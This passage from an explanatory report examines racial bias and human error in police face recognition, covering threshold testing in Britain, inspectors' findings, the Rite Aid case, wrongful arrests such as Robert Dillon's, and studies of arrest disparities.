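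College of Policing guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 passers-by in most operations. At a threshold of 50, whether Corsight's software meets that limit for Black women depends on the size of the watchlist. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory expects a false alert for about 1 in 375 Black women, so it judged the system not equitable. With a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rate is about 1 in 3,750, which is within the limit.

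At threshold 55 with the longer list, the estimated rate is about 1 in 1,200, just within the limit. But that estimate is based on one woman, and the true rate could easily be twice as high. The laboratory counts a difference as equitable if it isn't statistically significant, which makes a small test easier to pass than a large one. A safer rule would require enough volunteers to show that the rate for the worst-served group is below the limit.

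The ICO has also audited Essex Police. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), it says its latest audits, of Essex and Leicestershire, found both good practice and areas for improvement.

### The inspectors' report

The inspectorate published its report on searches of stored images in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) summarises it from the Guardian's coverage. The inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that there were weaknesses in the manual safeguards the government had relied on a year earlier.

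Some investigators did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they needed to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew this but did not always check enough. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

This undermines the argument for leaving the threshold low. A low threshold is defensible if trained people reliably reject the false matches, because the software then only suggests names and a person decides. If some officers treat a suggestion as proof, the software's bias can affect the people it wrongly suggests. Pete Fussey of the University of Southampton, a former police adviser on the technology, pointed out that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny of such systems.

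Some users had submitted probe images that were blurred or showed several faces, which makes a reliable match less likely. The laboratory's near-perfect figures therefore don't describe these searches, with either company's software. Forces had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted, which left the people in them at risk of false matches.

Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said police remained committed to using the searches ethically and proportionately. He welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of the campaign group Big Brother Watch said it was alarming that officers treated results as evidence. She added that police were not logging their use of the searches, so people might become suspects without learning why.

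### Plans for a law

The inspectors also said that Britain has no comprehensive law on police face recognition, and that this makes it harder for forces to know when they may use it and what safeguards they owe the public. The government had announced a week earlier that it would create one. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published on 4 November, was the government's response to a public consultation held from December 2025 to February 2026.

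The planned law would give police and other public bodies specific powers to use face recognition and similar technologies, along with specific obligations. It would also set up an independent body to take over and expand the work of the existing overseers. That body could monitor compliance and enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), a press announcement from the same day, says the law would cover future technologies as well as current ones.

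These are high-level proposals, and much depends on what the standards require. In 2024 the police chose the threshold, judged the drawbacks of raising it and reversed the decision among themselves, while the regulator knew nothing about the bias. An independent body could prevent a repeat if forces had to report every threshold change to it, and if the standards set a maximum false positive rate for each group. It would need to measure that rate on the blurred and badly lit images police actually search with, using the same settings they use.

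## Does a fairer algorithm lead to fairer treatment?

A fairer algorithm removes one source of unequal treatment, but people still decide whose picture to search for, whose photographs to keep in the database, whether a suggested match looks right and what to do next. Any of these decisions can put one group at a disadvantage, even if the software's error rate is the same for every group. Bot Mutiny reported that some British investigators treated matches as evidence. In the United States, the same practice has helped put innocent people in jail.

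### Equal error rates and unequal arrests

An invented city has two groups of 100,000 residents each. The software has a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in a million within each group and never confuses people from different groups. The police database holds 10,000 photographs of each group, so about 1% of searches for someone who isn't in the database return a stranger's photograph.

Police run 2,000 such searches for members of group A and 1,000 for members of group B. An innocent member of group A is therefore twice as likely to become a suspect, even though the error rates are equal.

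The next table adds two more differences. Police hold twice as many photographs of group A as of group B, and the officer who checks the results accepts 60% of the wrong candidates from group A and 50% of those from group B. Of the people the officer accepts, detectives then arrest a fifth without looking for further evidence.

| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for people who aren't in the database | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
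| Wrong people returned, equal numbers of photographs | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Wrong people returned, twice as many photographs of group A | 40 | 10 | 4.0 |
| Wrong people the officer accepts | 24 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Wrong people arrested | about 5 | 1 | 4.8 |

The differences multiply. If the software's false match rate had also been twice as high for group A, the final ratio would have been about 9.6. Fixing the software would then have halved it to about 4.8.

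If police search for group A more often because more of the suspects in reported crimes belong to it, that could justify the searches, but not the burden on people wrongly matched. They had nothing to do with those crimes and only happen to look like the culprit and have a photograph on file.

Past policing often determines whose photograph is on file. According to a letter from the Legal Aid Society (2025), which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, New York's police database contains only arrest and parole photographs. If officers have arrested one group more readily for the same behaviour, innocent people in that group face more false matches. A wrongful arrest can add another photograph to the database. A database of driving licence photographs would represent the population more evenly, but largely by exposing millions of people who have never been arrested to the risk of a false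 match.

### Where Rite Aid put its cameras

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in some of its shops from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. According to a December 2023 complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, about 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face recognition were in other areas. A shop in one of these other areas was therefore about six times as likely to have the system. Even if the software had been equally accurate for every racial group, customers in those areas would have been exposed to far more false alerts.

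The FTC found that the software was more likely to produce false positives in shops serving mainly Black and Asian areas. Over five days, it produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 shops for the same enrolled person, who can't have visited them all.

Rite Aid staff acted on alerts from the company's face recognition system by following customers, ordering them to leave or calling the police, and in one case they searched an 11-year-old girl. According to the FTC, Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy before using it, let staff add poor-quality photographs, trained staff badly and didn't track false alerts. The company said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations, but it accepted a five-year ban on using face recognition for surveillance.

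Better software would have prevented many of the false alerts. It wouldn't have changed which neighbourhoods Rite Aid chose to watch.

With a mobile app, each officer decides on the street whom to scan. In 2026, US immigration agents in Minnesota used an app called Mobile Fortify to scan people they encountered and search for them in government databases. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue in *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* that Black migrants are both more likely to be scanned and more likely to be misidentified by the software. Their opinion article doesn't count scans by race, but the argument about who gets scanned would hold however accurate the software became.

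### Can people catch the software's mistakes?

Police forces usually answer worries about false matches by saying that a person checks every result. Experiments suggest that most people aren't good at this. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) copied a task from the Australian passport office. Participants compared an application photograph with the eight most similar faces the software had found in a passport database, and had to say whether the applicant was among them. They were wrong more than half the time when the applicant was an adult and more than 60% of the time when the applicant was a child.

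Those participants were students, but passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist examiners, who had much more training and experience, beat both groups by about 20 percentage points. Practice alone evidently isn't enough, so a police force that assigns ordinary officers to check matches can't assume they will improve with time.

Checking the software's matches is difficult partly because the software has already removed the easy cases and left only lookalikes. The Federation of American Scientists says in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* that the software is often more accurate than the person checking it. It tends to make mistakes on faces that people also find hard.

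People also tend to go along with an answer they are shown. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how likely pairs of photographs were to show the same person. Some saw each pair with a label saying that a computer, or another human, had already judged it the same or different. The label shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. Those who saw labels could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as those who saw none, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces the same.

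Whether the label came from a computer or a human made no difference, even though the volunteers said they trusted human judgement less. A warning not to trust the machine may therefore do little good. Hiding the software's result from the reviewer and mixing the candidate in with other faces would be more promising.

Reviewers are also likely to do worse with faces of other races. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined data from 91 samples, totalling nearly 5,000 participants. People were 1.4 times as likely to recognise a face they had seen before if it was of their own race, and 1.56 times as likely to mistake a new face for one they had seen if it was of another race.

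Most of those experiments tested memory, whereas a reviewer can see both photographs. But *The Other-Race Effect Does Not Rely on Memory* (Megreya, White and Burton, 2011) reports the same weakness when British and Egyptian participants compared pictures side by side. If most reviewers are white, the human check will probably catch fewer mistakes about people of other races. The gap between 60% and 50% in the invented city is modest compared with the gap in the memory experiments.

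### Fifteen known wrongful arrests

By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States after false matches, mostly of Black people. In June, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) article *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number at 15, across ten states. Both figures are probably too low. The Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven such cases in New York alone over five years (The Chief, *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*), and defendants may never learn that a search led the police to them.

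Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit after face recognition software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded man with a partly hidden face. Another match led police to hold Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the woman in the security footage wasn't pregnant.

The large share of Black people among the known cases fits what tests of the software have found, but it can't show how much the software contributed. More searches for Black suspects, or more Black people in arrest databases, would produce the same pattern. White people have been wrongly jailed too. A grandmother from Tennessee spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she couldn't pay her bills. Her lawsuit alleges that police used a face recognition match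 as grounds for arrest without any supporting evidence, according to *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026).

The case of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, shows how several checks can fail in a row. Most of the details come from his lawsuit, in which the ACLU represents him, so the police may dispute some of them.

A man had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for him using security camera pictures that were "partially shadowed and off-axis", according to the lawsuit, quoted by CBS News. A rule against searching with poor pictures could have prevented the search.

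The software returned Dillon with a similarity score of 93%, which is not the probability that the match was correct. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports that the system ran on algorithms from Idemia. Idemia's software made no mistakes at suitable thresholds in the British laboratory test, but that test used clear photographs of volunteers and possibly a different version of the software.

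Three pieces of evidence pointed away from Dillon. When an investigator telephoned him in December 2023, he said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, according to *AI facial recognition technology under scrutiny in Florida lawsuit*. A restaurant employee had told police that the suspect was a "regular", which would be odd for a man who lived five hours away. Police also searched a database of number plates recorded by roadside cameras and found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area around the day of the crime.

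Police nevertheless put Dillon's photograph in a lineup, and a restaurant employee picked him out. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says this witness hadn't seen the crime, and CBS News reports the allegation that police never showed the victim any photographs.

Even an honest and attentive witness would have been a weak check on the software. In *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*, the ACLU explains that a false match usually looks like the culprit, while the other photographs in the lineup necessarily look less like him. The witness is therefore likely to choose the same wrong man as the software because he resembles the culprit.

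A witness's choice from a lineup is weaker evidence of guilt when software selected the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit. Suppose, for illustration, that the other evidence leaves a 50% chance that the suspect is guilty, and that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect only 5% of the time, being picked raises the chance of guilt to 92%. But if the software chose the suspect, the witness might pick him 40% of the time even if he is innocent, and being picked then raises the chance of guilt only to 60%.

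The last safeguard was the judge who had to approve the arrest. According to the lawsuit, the investigator left the poor quality of the pictures, the number plate search, the "regular" remark and Dillon's denial out of the warrant application. The judge signed the warrant, and deputies arrested Dillon in front of his wife in August 2024. He spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to pay for his release. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, but his mugshot is still online.

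Only the match itself was a fault in the software, and the other failures weren't unusual. The Washington Post found in January 2025 that 15 of the 23 police departments whose records it could examine had arrested people after a match, without independent evidence. Most of those departments had rules that called a match only a lead. *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) concludes that police should not have the technology, even if it is accurate. The Post's findings could equally support enforcing the existing rules, though departments have had years to do so.

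Police can also act on a match from another organization's system. In Reno, officers arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched him, according to Burt (2026), in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*. A police force that buys fairer software has no control over what a casino has installed.

### New York's missing reviews

The New York Police Department (NYPD) has more written safeguards than most police departments. An officer sends the probe image to a specialist unit. NYPD policy requires a second member of that unit to check any match and a supervisor to approve it before detectives see it.

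The city's Department of Investigation published a review of the system on 17 November 2026. According to The Chief, the review found that the NYPD mostly complied with the city's surveillance technology law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), which relies on other news coverage, says that the specialist unit ran about 26,000 searches in 2025 and that about 8,700 searches by the Intelligence Division went without a supervisor's approval. It describes the unapproved searches as a third of the department's total in one place and a third of the division's in another, so the true share is uncertain. The figures don't show how many matches from those searches were wrong.

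In April 2025, police acted on a false match and arrested Trevis Williams, a 36-year-old father, over an incident of public lewdness. The man they wanted was 5 foot 6, and Williams is 6 foot 2. Software that compares faces can't detect an eight-inch difference in height, but any officer could have noticed it. Police held him for two days. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case even after the defence told them it had evidence that he was nowhere near the scene.

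The NYPD's policy shows how easily the discussion becomes only about software. In November 2023, the department rewrote the section on unequal effects to reflect "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology", according to the revision history in *Facial Recognition* (2026). More accurate software does reduce false matches, but it doesn't affect whom officers search for or whether anyone compares a suspect's height with the description.

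### Has face recognition made arrests more unequal?

Individual cases can't show whether face recognition has changed racial disparities overall. *Facial recognition systems in policing and racial disparities in arrests* (Thaddeus Johnson, Natasha Johnson and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure this by comparing police agencies across the United States. It found larger gaps between Black and white arrest rates in agencies that used face recognition.

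Such a comparison can mislead because departments that buy face recognition differ in other ways from those that don't. They may be in bigger cities, or may already police some neighbourhoods more heavily. Statistical controls can adjust only for the differences that researchers have measured.

The number of arrests involved is also small. In its first five years of using face recognition, the NYPD made 2,878 arrests that resulted from it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. That is fewer than 600 a year, when the department was making well over 200,000 arrests a year. Even if everyone arrested through face recognition had been Black, the Black share of all arrests would have risen by less than a third of a percentage point. A large difference between agencies is therefore probably due to something other than face recognition, and any real effect of the technology could be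 too small to detect.

*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2024), a second study with the same lead author, reached a more favourable result. It followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. Because the cities adopted the technology in different years, the researchers could compare the change in each city after adoption with the change over the same period in cities that had not adopted it. The researchers found that homicide and other serious violence fell after adoption, and that racial disparities in arrests for violent offences did not grow.

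This design is better because it accounts for lasting differences between cities. But a city may adopt face recognition along with other reforms, and it's hard to see how so few arrests could noticeably reduce homicide. The study also covers only violent offences, while several of the known wrongful arrests were for theft or fraud. Detroit police, for example, arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after software mistook him for a shoplifter. Together, the two studies leave open how face recognition affects arrest disparities.

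### Compared with eyewitnesses and unaided officers

Defenders of police face recognition can fairly point out that detectives without it rely more on witnesses, who are often wrong. *Double-Blind Photo Lineups Using Actual Eyewitnesses* (Wells, Steblay and Dysart, 2015) covers 494 witnesses to real crimes in the United States. Each lineup contained one suspect and several people whom police knew to be innocent. Of the witnesses who picked anybody, 36% picked someone known to be innocent. Since people are worse at recognising faces of other races, these mistakes are unlikely to affect all racial groups equally.

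Officers' own decisions are not neutral either. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States* (Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues, 2020) covered nearly 100 million traffic stops. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when officers can't easily see a driver's race, which suggests that race influences whom they stop in daylight. In New York, 91% of the people stopped by specialised police units in 2025 were Black or Hispanic (Lane, 2026, *NYPD's specialized units conduct unconstitutional stops at higher rate, court monitor finds*). That figure alone doesn't prove bias, because it depends on where the units patrol, but the court's monitor also found that these units made unconstitutional stops more often than the rest of the department.

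Good face recognition software compares well with people on accuracy. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested several groups of people and four algorithms on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. Scores showed how often a person or algorithm rated two photographs of the same person as more alike than photographs of two different people. The typical student scored 68%, the typical forensic examiner 93% and the best algorithm 96%. Combining that algorithm's ratings with one examiner's gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings.

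Testers can also run the software on thousands of people from each group, measure the gap and reject the product if the gap is too large, which they can't do with a witness to a robbery. Face recognition can help the defence too. In 2022 lawyers for Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man accused of killing a friend by reckless driving, used it to find the passer-by who had pulled him from the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case.

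These are good reasons to think that a system in which trained examiners check clear pictures could be fairer than what came before, but few of the people in the known wrongful arrests had that protection. Police also usually use the software to choose the suspect whom a witness then sees, as in Dillon's case, rather than in place of a witness. Choosing the suspect this way makes the witness's evidence weaker than it would have been without the software.

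Under a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face recognition match, or on a match followed directly by a photo lineup. They need independent evidence that links the person to the crime. This rule protects people from every false match, including matches to a lookalike whom no algorithm or examiner could tell apart from the culprit. It does less about the unequal searches in the invented city, because residents of group A would still be investigated more often, even if fewer of them went to jail.
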